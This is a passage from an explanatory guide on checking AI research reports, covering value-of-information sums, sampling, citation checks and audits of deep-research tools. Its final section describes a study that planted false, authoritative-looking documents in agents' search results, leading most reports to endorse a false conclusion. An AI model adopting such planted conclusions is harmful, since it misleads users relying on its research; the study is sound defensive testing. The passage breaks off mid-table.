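Suppose the owner thinks there is a 25% chance that the report's figure for the house's annual heat demand, 12,000 kilowatt-hours, is badly wrong, that a check would catch the error 80% of the time, and that buying an unsuitable system would cost £5,000. The check is then worth up to 0.25 × 0.8 × £5,000 = £1,000. Comparing the figure with a year of gas bills takes half an hour and is clearly worthwhile, as is a £300 survey by a heating engineer. A £1,200 investigation would cost more than it could be expected to save.

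The rule assumes that catching an error fully prevents the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a worker can hand a task to an AI and decide how hard to verify the result. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task, which takes effort and may fail. If finding the right figure costs another £500 and succeeds 90% of the time, catching the error is worth 0.9 × £5,000 − £500 = £4,000, and the most the owner should pay for the check falls from £1,000 to £800.

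Nobody knows these probabilities precisely. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes how lawyers rarely have evidence of where a given tool fails on a given task. Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's guidance on AI, allows less checking when earlier tests give a reasonable basis for relying on the results. A lawyer who can't run such tests has to verify everything or accept a significant risk, and verifying everything can use up the time the tool saved.

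Published error rates, covered in the next section, give a starting point for estimating the chance of error. The reader can also work out how likely an error must be for a check to be worth its cost. If an error would cost £5,000 and the check has an 80% chance of catching it, a £20 check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 0.5%, and a £1,200 check when it is above 30%. A rough guess at the chance of error is good enough for most cheap checks on expensive decisions.

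In Huang and colleagues' model, the first effort catches the obvious errors and each further error takes more effort to find. It therefore makes sense to start with the cheapest check and pay for a better one only if doubt remains. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) works out when to stop. Suppose a survey costs £200, wrongly accepting a claim costs £5,000, and wrongly rejecting it costs £1,000. After the cheap check, the owner should accept the claim if it is more than 96% likely to be right (1 − 200/5,000) and reject it if it is less than 20% likely (200/1,000). In between, the survey is worth paying for. This calculation assumes that the survey is always right and that the owner can accurately judge how likely the claim is to be right.

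If a claim is not decisive, an error in it can't make the choice worse, so by this rule even a quick check is worth nothing. Language models often get this wrong. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), models decided whether to buy a test of an unreliable partner in 74 scenarios. In 17 of them, neither available test could reduce later losses, because no result would have changed the best decision. In another scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. People can waste effort in the same way when they verify whatever is easiest to look up.

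A check is worth less when the reader can undo the decision, because the loss is then only the harm done before someone notices the mistake, plus the cost of correcting it. If the report recommends the wrong electricity tariff and the reader can switch after a month, the loss might be £30, and a check would be worth 0.25 × 0.8 × £30 = £6. For surgery or a missed legal deadline, the whole loss counts. A mistake that stays hidden for years also counts as irreversible, even if it would have been easy to correct at the start.

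Sometimes people can try a small, reversible step before committing to a larger one. Before ordering a heat pump, the owner could run the existing boiler at a heat pump's lower water temperature during a cold week and see whether the old radiators keep the house warm. Some decisions can be reversed only for a limited time. Steven Feldman could have withdrawn his brief when MacMull sent him the list of false citations, which would have made the later penalties much easier to avoid.

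### What a clean random sample shows

The rule gives no reason to check claims that cannot affect the choice, but checking a sample of them helps the reader estimate how often this tool was wrong on this subject. The reader can then use that estimate when applying the rule to the decisive claims. Checking the sample may also reveal that the reader wrongly marked a claim as unimportant. The sample has to be random, so the reader should number the claims and use a random-number generator to select them.

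If a reader checks n claims and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. This is the error rate r at which the chance of finding no errors, (1 − r)ⁿ, is 5%. After 20 checks with no errors, the limit is 14%. The table also shows how often a random sample would miss every error in a report of 60 claims.

| Random checks, all clean | 95% upper limit on error rate | Chance of missing all errors if 6 of 60 claims are wrong | Chance of missing the error if 1 of 60 is wrong |
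|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 58% | 92% |
| 10 | 26% | 32% | 83% |
| 20 | 14% | 8% | 67% |
| 30 | 10% | 1% | 50% |

The upper limit assumes the claims were sampled from a very large number, so it is slightly too high for a short report. If a reader checks 20 of a report's 60 claims and finds them all correct, the report could still plausibly contain six errors, or 10%. A single error in the 20 would raise the upper limit from 14% to about 22%. After finding one, the reader should check everything produced by the same process, as Adam Feldman advised for legal citations.

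These figures also assume that checks catch every error. If they catch only 80%, 20 clean results are compatible with an error rate of 17%.

Checking a sample of claims can show that errors are not very common, but it is a poor way to find one or two of them. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much a clean sample should reassure a reader who thinks a report is equally likely to contain no false claims or two. If the reader checks five claims out of ten and finds nothing wrong, confidence that the report is free of errors rises from 50% to 82%. If the reader checks five out of 80, it rises only to 53%, because 88% of reports with two false claims would also pass. Reaching 80% confidence takes five checks for the ten-claim report and 40 for the 80-claim one.

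Bańka and Chudziak confirmed this pattern in simulations, using claims that people had already labelled as supported or not. When the number of errors grew in proportion to the length, a clean sample lost much less of its value. The simulations show that the formula works on such collections, but not how errors are distributed in real reports. The hardest case is a long, mostly accurate report with a few serious mistakes. Asking the tool for a shorter report makes those mistakes easier to find, and checking every decisive claim means the most important ones aren't left to chance.

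Even a low error rate can be too high when a recommendation needs several claims to be right. If it depends on five independent claims, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 59% (0.9⁵). For that chance to be 90%, each claim would have to be about 98% likely to be right.

Claims in one report are often not independent. In the heat-pump report, the guessed heat demand determines the electricity use, the annual bill and the saving, so a mistake in it makes all four wrong. If five claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, were always right or wrong together, the chance that all were right would be 90%. If they were independent, it would be 59%, and partial dependence of this kind gives a figure in between. Checking the shared assumption tests all the claims that depend on it. Redoing the sums for the other claims does not test that assumption, because the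 sums can be correct even if the starting figure is wrong.

For a given report and sample size, the chance that a random sample misses every error depends only on how many claims are wrong, even if the errors all come from one source. Checking ten neighbouring claims can be little better than checking one, because all ten may rest on the same page of a source. A reader who finds no errors in a sample from the chapter on costs also learns little about the chapter on grants.

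### Full checks and spot checks

Some kinds of claim justify checking every one, however many there are. Courts require lawyers to read every authority they cite, so checking only a sample would not meet their duty. Where no such rule applies, the case for checking every claim depends on how the tool produced the claims.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a course at Lehigh University that teaches students to adjust their effort in this way. They verify every reference that a general-purpose chatbot generates from memory, because such references are often false. When a tool such as Elicit extracts information from a paper in its index, they check a stratified sample of 25%, taking a share from each group of extractions. The reasoning is sound, since copying a figure from an open document is easier than recalling a citation. But Gogovi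 reports no test of whether 25% is enough, and the course's survey measured students' confidence in their skills, not how many errors they missed.

A fixed percentage seems a poor standard for deciding how many extractions to check. A quarter of 40 extractions is ten, and ten clean checks leave an upper limit of 26% on the error rate. A quarter of 400 is 100, and 100 clean checks lower that limit to 3%. In both cases, a single serious error has a 75% chance of being missed. Anyone estimating the error rate should choose a number of checks rather than a percentage. If an error in a particular extraction would be unacceptable, that extraction should be checked directly.

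Deep-research tools partly fit both of Gogovi's categories because they retrieve documents but also fill gaps from memory, as Perplexity's tool did when it invented chapters on corrosion inhibitors. A reader can apply the distinction to each claim, checking only a sample of the figures that link to an accessible table but every reference that lacks a working link.

### When checking costs too much

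Checking can cost more than the alternatives. Huang and colleagues' model compares three options: doing the work oneself, accepting the AI's result, and verifying it first. The same method works for a personal decision, where consulting a professional is a fourth option. For each option, the reader adds the cost of the work to the expected loss from a wrong answer.

Suppose again that a wrong answer costs £5,000. The AI's report is free and 75% likely to be right. The reader's own research would take £400 worth of time and be 90% likely to be right. Checking the report costs £150 and catches 80% of errors. If the check finds an error, the reader does the research themselves. A professional charges £600 and is right 97% of the time.

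| Option | Cost of work | Chance of a wrong answer | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the report | £0 | 25% | £1,250 | £1,250 |
| Check it and redo the work if wrong | £230 | 7% | £350 | £580 |
| Do the research oneself | £400 | 10% | £500 | £900 |
| Pay a professional | £600 | 3% | £150 | £750 |

The £230 is £150 for the check plus £80 for the 20% chance of spending £400 on new research. Checking is the cheapest option here, but hiring the professional becomes cheaper once the check costs more than £320. If no professional is available, the reader's own research becomes cheaper than checking once the check costs more than £470.

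The reader's ability to spot errors matters even more than the price. One reviewer told Fang and colleagues that people who do not know a field well cannot verify 90% of its citations. If the reader in this example caught only 20% of errors, the total for checking would rise from £580 to £1,195, more than the professional's £750. Huang and colleagues find that small differences in the ability to verify can abruptly change which option is best.

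A reader can also pay for help with only the hardest part. The owner of the 1930s house can look up energy prices and compare the estimated heat demand with past gas bills, then pay a heating engineer to judge how the heat pump would perform with the old radiators. The engineer doesn't need to read the report to do that.

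## Checking that a cited source exists and supports the claim

When a decisive claim carries a citation, the natural check is to open the source and read the passage. This usually takes a few minutes. The common mistake is to stop too early, once the link has opened and the page turns out to be about the right subject. The full check has six steps:

1. Open the link.
2. If it is dead, look for a saved copy in the Internet Archive.
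3. Confirm that the author, date and title match the citation.
4. Find the passage that should support the claim.
5. Compare the number, unit, population, date and qualifiers.
6. Trace the figure to its first publication.

### From the link to the first publication

An ordinary browser is best for checking that a cited source exists, because many websites block automated checkers. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used a full browser to retry 383 web addresses where an automated request had been refused. Only 0.3% were dead, and the rest led to a readable page, a paywall or a block. If a chatbot reports that a journal article is missing, the site may have blocked the chatbot.

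The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, saves copies of web pages that anyone can look up by address and date in its Wayback Machine. A saved copy shows that the page existed, and the reader can check the claim against its text. Links to real pages often die. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 have disappeared. Saved copies also help when a live page has changed. If the heat-pump report quotes an electricity tariff that the supplier's page no longer shows, a copy from the week of the search may settle whether the tool misread it.

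If the archive has no copy, the reader can remove any tracking tag from the end of the address and try again. If that fails, the reader can search for the exact title, first on the web and then on the publisher's site.

A working link can still lead to the wrong work. Rao and colleagues describe an early test in which ChatGPT supplied five references on a medical topic. None of the titles existed, and their PubMed ID numbers belonged to unrelated papers. They also summarise an analysis of 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About two-thirds were completely invented, 27% had some false details, and 4% used another work's identifier. A borrowed identifier can open a working page where only the title would reveal the error, although Rao and colleagues argue that testing addresses would catch every type of fabrication. A familiar journal name doesn't show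 that an article exists either. In a 2023 study of ChatGPT's references, every invented article was attributed to a real journal.

The reader can find the passage by searching the page for the figure and for an unusual word from the claim. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing deep-research reports, gives its automated checker instructions that also suit people. The checker must judge the body of the source, not a search engine's snippet. It must not supply a missing premise, and it must mark a source that supports only part of a claim as partial support.

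If the passage is behind a paywall, the claim is still unchecked, even if the free abstract seems to support it. Rao and colleagues cite a test in which automated checking was almost perfect when the source was open but only 66% to 80% accurate when it was not.

If the cited page took its figure from somewhere else, the last step is to follow the references back to the original measurements and read the tables as well as the summary. For example, Rao and colleagues report 53,090 addresses from ten AI systems in their abstract, but the counts for those ten in the study's table add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the collection the researchers used.

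### Typical mismatches

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that can be caught only by comparing the number in an answer with the number in its source. An AI agent had to look up the performance of an image-captioning model. It opened the abstract of the right paper, which reports a 2.8% improvement in CIDEr, a score for caption quality, but its answer gave the improvement as 6.2%. The paper was real, the link worked, and the agent had named the right measure. Rosset and colleagues think that even people would probably miss the error.

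Other mismatches leave the number intact and change what it refers to. These made-up examples could all come from the heat-pump report:

| What to compare | In the source | In the report |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 12,000 kWh of gas burned | 12,000 kWh of heat needed |
| Population | Houses built after 2000 | Older houses |
| Date | Savings at 2022 energy prices | Savings today |
| Qualifier | 20% saving with larger radiators | 20% saving |
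| Certainty | Savings "may reach" 20% | Savings are 20% |

The first of these would make the owner overestimate the heat demand, because a boiler wastes part of the energy in the gas. Anyone searching the page for "12,000" would find it and might stop checking.

Two trials can have different results and both be right if they tested different conditions. For example, a second trial that found savings of only 5% in houses with their old radiators might not contradict the first. *CompareDR* tells its checker not to treat results from different operating conditions as contradictory.

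Background knowledge can also mislead the person checking. Rosset and colleagues asked people to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, then showed them an automated verifier's reasoning. One annotator had accepted an agent's list of services at a parcel pick-up point because they sounded normal for the company, although nothing the agent had seen mentioned them. In another task, the agent had selected "weekly" on one house-cleaning site, then recommended a provider from a different source without confirming that it offered weekly visits. A good defence is to point to the exact words that support each part of the claim.

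Some mismatches arise because the model writes a sentence from memory and then looks for a page to cite for it. Rao and colleagues cite research that found this pattern in up to 57% of citations from systems that retrieve documents. A page chosen this way will be on the right subject, but it may not contain the figure it is cited for.

### How many cited addresses never existed

Rao and colleagues tested the first two steps on a large scale. They extracted every web address from answers that ten AI systems had given to research questions in Chinese and English, tested each address automatically, and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine. They called a dead address stale if the archive held a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it held none. Between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses were hallucinated by this definition, and between 5% and 18% were dead, whether stale or hallucinated.

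| System | Addresses | Dead | Dead, no archived copy | Dead, archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

The two deep-research tools together hallucinated 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But Gemini supplied 73% of the addresses behind the 10.7% figure, and OpenAI's tool did better than six of the eight search models, so the gap reflects Gemini 2.5 Pro more than deep research in general.

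Gemini's reports cited an average of 113 web addresses, of which about 15 would have had neither a working page nor an archived copy. OpenAI's cited an average of 41, of which one or two would have had neither. Someone who opened five of Gemini's links at random would have had about an even chance of finding no hallucinated ones (0.867⁵ = 49%).

Rao and colleagues also gave 2,177 expert-written questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models, all with search. Dead links made up 4.2% of the addresses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in medicine. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages move or disappear more often as guidelines change, so a dead link in a medical report may well have worked once.

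### What a missing archived copy proves

The Wayback Machine has not saved the whole web, so a page can be real and still have no copy there. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this but still call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds. Their reasons are weak. One is that they did not count an address as dead if it refused the automated request, but almost all of those addresses were live, so this left out very few dead links.

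Other choices could have made the rates too high. The main test counted failed connections as dead links, although about half of the failures in a later sample were live or blocked pages. The researchers also used answers that another team had collected earlier, so some pages may have gone offline before the test. But the rates could also be too low, because some websites show a generic page for any address, which can make an invented one look real.

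Still, many of these addresses were probably invented. Four of OpenAI's search models together produced about 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. It had copies of 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep-research tool. If the 110 had been ordinary pages that later disappeared, the archive would almost certainly have had some of them. However, a stray character or tracking tag in the address of a real source could produce the same pattern.

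For a single dead link, a missing archive copy is stronger evidence that the source was invented if the archive covers that kind of page well. Suppose half of all dead links are invented and the archive has copies of 80% of the real pages that died. Out of 100 dead links, 50 invented ones and 10 real ones would have no copy, so a missing copy would mean an 83% chance of invention. If the archive had only 40% of the real pages, as might happen with small local websites, the chance would be 63%. It is therefore worth searching for the title before concluding that a source is fake.

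### The urlhealth tool

Rao and colleagues released a free program called urlhealth that automates the first two steps. It labels each address as live, dead with an archived copy, probably hallucinated, or unknown. When they let three models use it while answering 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

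These figures seem to apply only to the final answers. Of all the addresses GPT-5.1 proposed, 2.4% were dead or probably hallucinated. urlhealth also depends on the model acting on its results. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead.

The status of 10% to 20% of addresses remained unknown, mostly because of paywalls and blocks. When the researchers opened 600 of these addresses in a full browser, 89% were live or belonged to a working site that restricted access.

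The experiment measured whether links worked, not whether the pages supported the claims. A model told to remove dead links could replace an invented source with a real but irrelevant page. Once the links are known to work, the next step is still to check that each page supports the claim it is cited for.

### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the later steps too. The team, at the accounting firm PwC, ran 14 models in its own research agent and gave them 130 questions. A program split each report into sentences, paired them with their citations and downloaded the cited pages. It recorded whether each link worked, and a language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

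Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. Among the 11 frontier models, meaning the leading commercial ones, the share of supported claims ranged from 39% to 77%. The other three were open models, which often failed to produce a cited report at all. These are some of the frontier results:

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
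| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicked every link GPT-5.4 cited would have found almost nothing wrong, yet more than half of its claims failed when checked against the cited pages. The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports the claim. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain, so some failed claims may be true.

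The method probably fails some claims that a careful person would pass. The parser assigns a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the heat-pump report has three sentences on running costs followed by one link, and the linked page covers only the last, the first two fail. The judge also tests each sentence against one page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines figures from two pages can fail against both. *CompareDR* avoids this by letting several sources jointly support a claim.

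The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't state whether the support judge had the same limit. If it did, it would have missed evidence further down a long page.

It is also unclear how often the judge was right about the material it did receive. The team reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand to calibrate it, but did not publish how often they agreed with it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) has since introduced a set of human-reviewed labels for testing judges on this same pipeline.

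For these reasons, 39% to 77% is a rough guide to how often a citation supports its claim. The comparison between working links and supported claims is more reliable, because the gap between them is too large for these faults to explain easily.

### When more searching weakens the citations

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make before writing. The share of supported claims fell in both:

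| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall of about 42% that Onweller and colleagues report in their abstract is in percentage points, averaging a fall of 61.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 for Claude. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 fell 79% and Claude fell 28%, an average of 53%. A reader who mistook the 42% for a relative fall would expect a score of 80% to drop to about 46%, but a fall of 42 points would take it to 38%.

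The links stayed on topic throughout, with relevance scores above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models became overloaded and confused facts from different pages, which is plausible. The scoring rules may also explain part of the decline, because a model with more material may write more sentences that combine sources, or longer passages with one link at the end, and the pipeline penalises both.

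The samples may also be small. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of citations behind each percentage, and 78.6% could be as few as 11 out of 14. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between two and ten calls, only 9 between ten and 100, and another 20 at the last step. This uneven decline is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures, though both models did decline.

Asking a narrower question is safer than limiting the tool to two searches, because with so few it might never find the field trial the homeowner needs. A separate request about heat pumps with old radiators gives the model fewer pages to mix up than a request for everything about home heating.

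### DRACO

*DRACO* (2026) grades reports against lists of things a good answer should contain. Perplexity built the benchmark from requests its users made in September and October 2025, choosing ones where they seemed unhappy with the answer. Experts helped write an average of 39 criteria for each of 100 tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro decided which criteria each report met. A report's score is the share of available points it earned, after penalties for serious faults.

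| System | Factual accuracy | Citation quality | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 67.9% | 64.6% | 90.3% |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.5) | 62.9% | 62.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 57.9% | 56.2% | 73.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9% | 51.5% | 87.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51.4% | 45.8% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7% | 42.1% | 65.4% |
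| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 39.7% | 42.5% | 58.1% |

A report loses accuracy points for leaving out required facts as well as for false claims, so a score of 67.9% does not mean that 32% of the claims were false. The citation quality score mostly measures whether a report cites the right primary documents. Every system scored highest on presentation, and Gemini's reports were presented nearly as well as Perplexity's best but scored far lower on accuracy and citations.

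Perplexity's tool came first on Perplexity's own test, which calls for some suspicion. Parts of the design put the tool at a disadvantage, because the requests came from people who disliked its answers and the team sent a task back for revision if the tool scored above 90%. But it also ran on newer models than OpenAI's tools, which dated from June 2025.

The scores depended heavily on which model was the judge. Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The top four systems ranked in the same order under all three judges, so *DRACO* is more useful for ranking those systems than for estimating how often any of them is wrong.

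### Why the studies disagree

Several audits cover OpenAI's deep-research tool, and their results differ widely. Rao and colleagues cite a figure from one of them, DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 benchmark. For another, *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), Fan, Niu and colleagues collected reports from four commercial tools in August and September 2025 and had GPT-4o compare each claim with its source.

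| Audit | What counts as success | Result for OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | The page supports the claim | 78% |
| Zhan and colleagues | The claim is neither fabricated nor misattributed | 78% |
| Fan and colleagues | The page fully supports the claim | 71% |
| OPPO team (o3) | The citation supports the claim | about 66% |
| *DRACO* (o3) | Points earned for citation quality | 45.8% |

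The treatment of partial support explains some of the differences. Fan and colleagues gave 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, and published both the average score and the share with full support. The other two shares follow by subtraction:

| Tool | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% |
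| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI's tool ranks first of the four when only full support counts and last when partial support also counts, while Gemini goes from last to first. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but that would not explain why the other three tools' rankings change.

Dead links also reduce the share of citations that support their claims. According to Rao and colleagues, DeepResearch Bench assumes that the cited pages can be opened. If 10% of links are dead and 78% of the rest support their claims, only about 70% of all citations do.

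The audits give conflicting results on whether a newer model is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Opus 4.5 for supported claims in Onweller and colleagues' test, but 14 points higher for citation quality in *DRACO*. This could happen if the newer model searches more widely and finds more of the right documents but describes them less exactly, though neither study tested that explanation.

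The newest models in these audits, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from early 2026. Their makers have since released successors, and the scores may not hold for those. Checking a random sample of a tool's own citations gives a better estimate of its citation accuracy than any of these tables.

Until then, anyone deciding whether to pay for a check could assume that between a quarter and a half of cited claims lack full support. Even if only one in ten of those is false, that is 2.5% to 5% of all cited claims, well above the 0.5% at which the £20 check on a £5,000 decision covered its cost.

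A citation can pass all six steps even if its source is unreliable. For example, a citation to the installer's advertisement promising that heat pumps halve fuel bills could pass. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that traces a claim through its citation and the cited passage to the reliability of the source.

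## Looking outside the report for missing and contrary evidence

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-5 Deep Research why we should ban bottled water, and then why we should not. Each report argued mainly for the side its question took. The report against a ban cited a university where the number of plastic bottles in the waste rose by 8.5% after it banned bottled water, because students switched to other drinks. A reader could confirm that figure and every other citation in the report without seeing the arguments for a ban.

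Citation checks also miss claims that have no citation. In the same audit, the deep-research reports from Gemini and Perplexity had about one citation for every five statements. Even a source that supports a claim exactly can be out of date or, like the installer's page, written to sell something.

Several sources can also repeat one original. Suppose three pages give the same figure and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If three teams measured it independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8% (0.2³). If two of the pages copied the third, that chance is still 20%.

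Omitted evidence is the hardest to notice because the report doesn't link to it, so the reader has to look for it elsewhere. Zhan and colleagues found that deep-research tools sometimes retrieve relevant evidence and then leave it out of the report.

### One-sided answers in DeepTRACE

DeepTRACE measures how often reports leave out the other side. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, mostly at Salesforce, presented the final version at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They used 303 questions: 168 from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. They put the questions to the products' public websites and dated the results 27 August 2025.

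A program split each answer into statements and downloaded the listed sources. It then built two grids, one showing which sources each statement cited and the other showing which sources actually supported it. GPT-5 filled in the second grid, making about 80,000 judgements. The team calculated eight measures from the grids and from the wording of the answers. The first two apply only to the debate questions. These are the results for the deep-research tools:

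| Measure | GPT-5 | You.com | You.com ARI | Perplexity | Copilot Think Deeper | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers (nothing for, or nothing against) | 54.7% | 63.1% | 0.0% | 63.1% | 94.8% | 80.1% |
| Overconfident answers (one-sided and in the most confident language) | 15.2% | 19.6% | n/a | 5.6% | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| Statements relevant to the question | 87.5% | 45.5% | 37.15% | 22.5% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
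| Listed sources that the answer never cites | 0.0% | 66.3% | 0.0% | 57.5% | 32.6% | 14.5% |
| Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5% | 74.6% | 62.85% | 97.5% | 90.2% | 53.6% |
| Listed sources needed to support the statements | 87.5% | 63.2% | 42.65% | 5.5% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
| Citation accuracy (citations whose source supports the statement) | 79.1% | 72.3% | 39.33% | 58.0% | 62.1% | 50.3% |
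| Citation thoroughness (supporting sources that the answer cites) | 87.5% | 83.5% | 96.77% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 27.1% |

An answer needed only one statement on each side to count as balanced, and more than half of GPT-5's answers failed that test. But an answer made up entirely of neutral statements also failed, which may have inflated Copilot's failure rate, since few of its statements were relevant. Many of the questions were also one-sided, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" These could reasonably be taken as requests for one side's reasons, and someone who asks a tool to argue for one side should expect the answer to leave out the other.

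A report that covers both sides can still be badly sourced. You.com's ARI, a second research product from the same company, always included both sides, but only 39% of its citations supported the statements they were cited for.

The team also tested ordinary AI search, and concluded that deep research reduces overconfidence but remains one-sided. Setting the two modes side by side shows how much this varies by company:

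| Product | One-sided, search | One-sided, deep research | Overconfident, search | Overconfident, deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 83.4% | 63.1% | 81.6% | 5.6% |
| Microsoft (Bing, Copilot) | 48.7% | 94.8% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| You.com | 51.6% | 63.1% | 19.4% | 19.6% |
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | 69.7% | 54.7% | 16.4% | 15.2% |

Overconfidence fell sharply at Perplexity and Microsoft and hardly changed at the other two, but one-sidedness rose at Microsoft and You.com. A report can therefore be full of "may" and "suggests" and still leave out the opposing case entirely, so careful wording isn't a sign that it covers both sides.

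The figures for unsupported statements are less trustworthy. For GPT-5 Deep Research, GPT-5 with search and ARI, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. The study defines these as different measures, so this should happen only by coincidence, and one figure may have been calculated by subtracting the other from 100. Perplexity's 97.5% rate of unsupported statements is also hard to reconcile with its 58% citation accuracy, since a statement with an accurate citation has, by definition, a source that supports it.

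The judge's verdicts on support also matched human ones imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.62 in a sample of 100. About 15% of the sources failed to open, and a statement supported only by one of them would have counted as unsupported.

The abstract gives citation accuracy as 40–80%, which matches the deep-research results in the table after rounding. For Gemini, however, the study's text gives 40.3% while its table gives 50.3%. The companies have since replaced many of these models, so the figures may not describe current ones, but one-sidedness and citation accuracy still need separate checks.

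### What one false document can do

A report with sound citations can still be wrong if it leaves out evidence or relies on a false document. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the second problem in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* using a system called MisKnow-Agent. For each of 100 research tasks, the system produced professional-looking documents that supported one false conclusion. The researchers added these documents to the agents' private search results without publishing them on the web. They counted only the reports that endorsed the false conclusion, not those that merely mentioned or rejected it.

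Researchers tested two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different language models. No report reached the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Adding more documents made little difference, with 61.0% reaching it at three documents and 58.3% at five.

These percentages apply only when a false document is among the search results. Estimating how often that happens on the open web would require knowing how common such documents are and how often tools retrieve them.

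A false document misled the agent more often when it appeared late in the research. The agent adopted the document's conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document appeared at the start, and in 85.5% when it appeared just before the agent wrote the report. One likely reason is that the agent ran no further searches that could contradict a late document. The document's position in the search results barely mattered.

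The agents were also misled more often by documents that looked authoritative. Documents that looked like academic papers misled them 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. Documents attributed to highly authoritative institutions misled them 61.0% of the time, compared with 46.2% for low-authority ones. Gemini Deep Research, which the team also tested, was much better at discounting weak institutions. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the institution seemed authoritative and in only 8% when the institution did not. Gemini received the documents as files supplied by the user, which it might treat differently from pages it finds itself.

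Gemini was also more sensitive to repetition. One document misled it in 27% of reports, and three misled it in 54%. The documents carried the names of different institutions, but they all came from the same system and supported the same invented conclusion, so counting links would have misled a reader too.

The three models that ran the open-source agents were among the five that had vetted the documents beforehand. The researchers kept only documents that all five classified as false when asked to verify them individually, so their rejections are weak evidence of how well models spot falsehoods in general. But the test shows that a model can adopt a false document's conclusion during a long research task even though it rejects that document when asked about it directly. That is a reason to take a decisive claim out of the report and investigate it separately.

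Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow, where between 60% and 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion without any defence:

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
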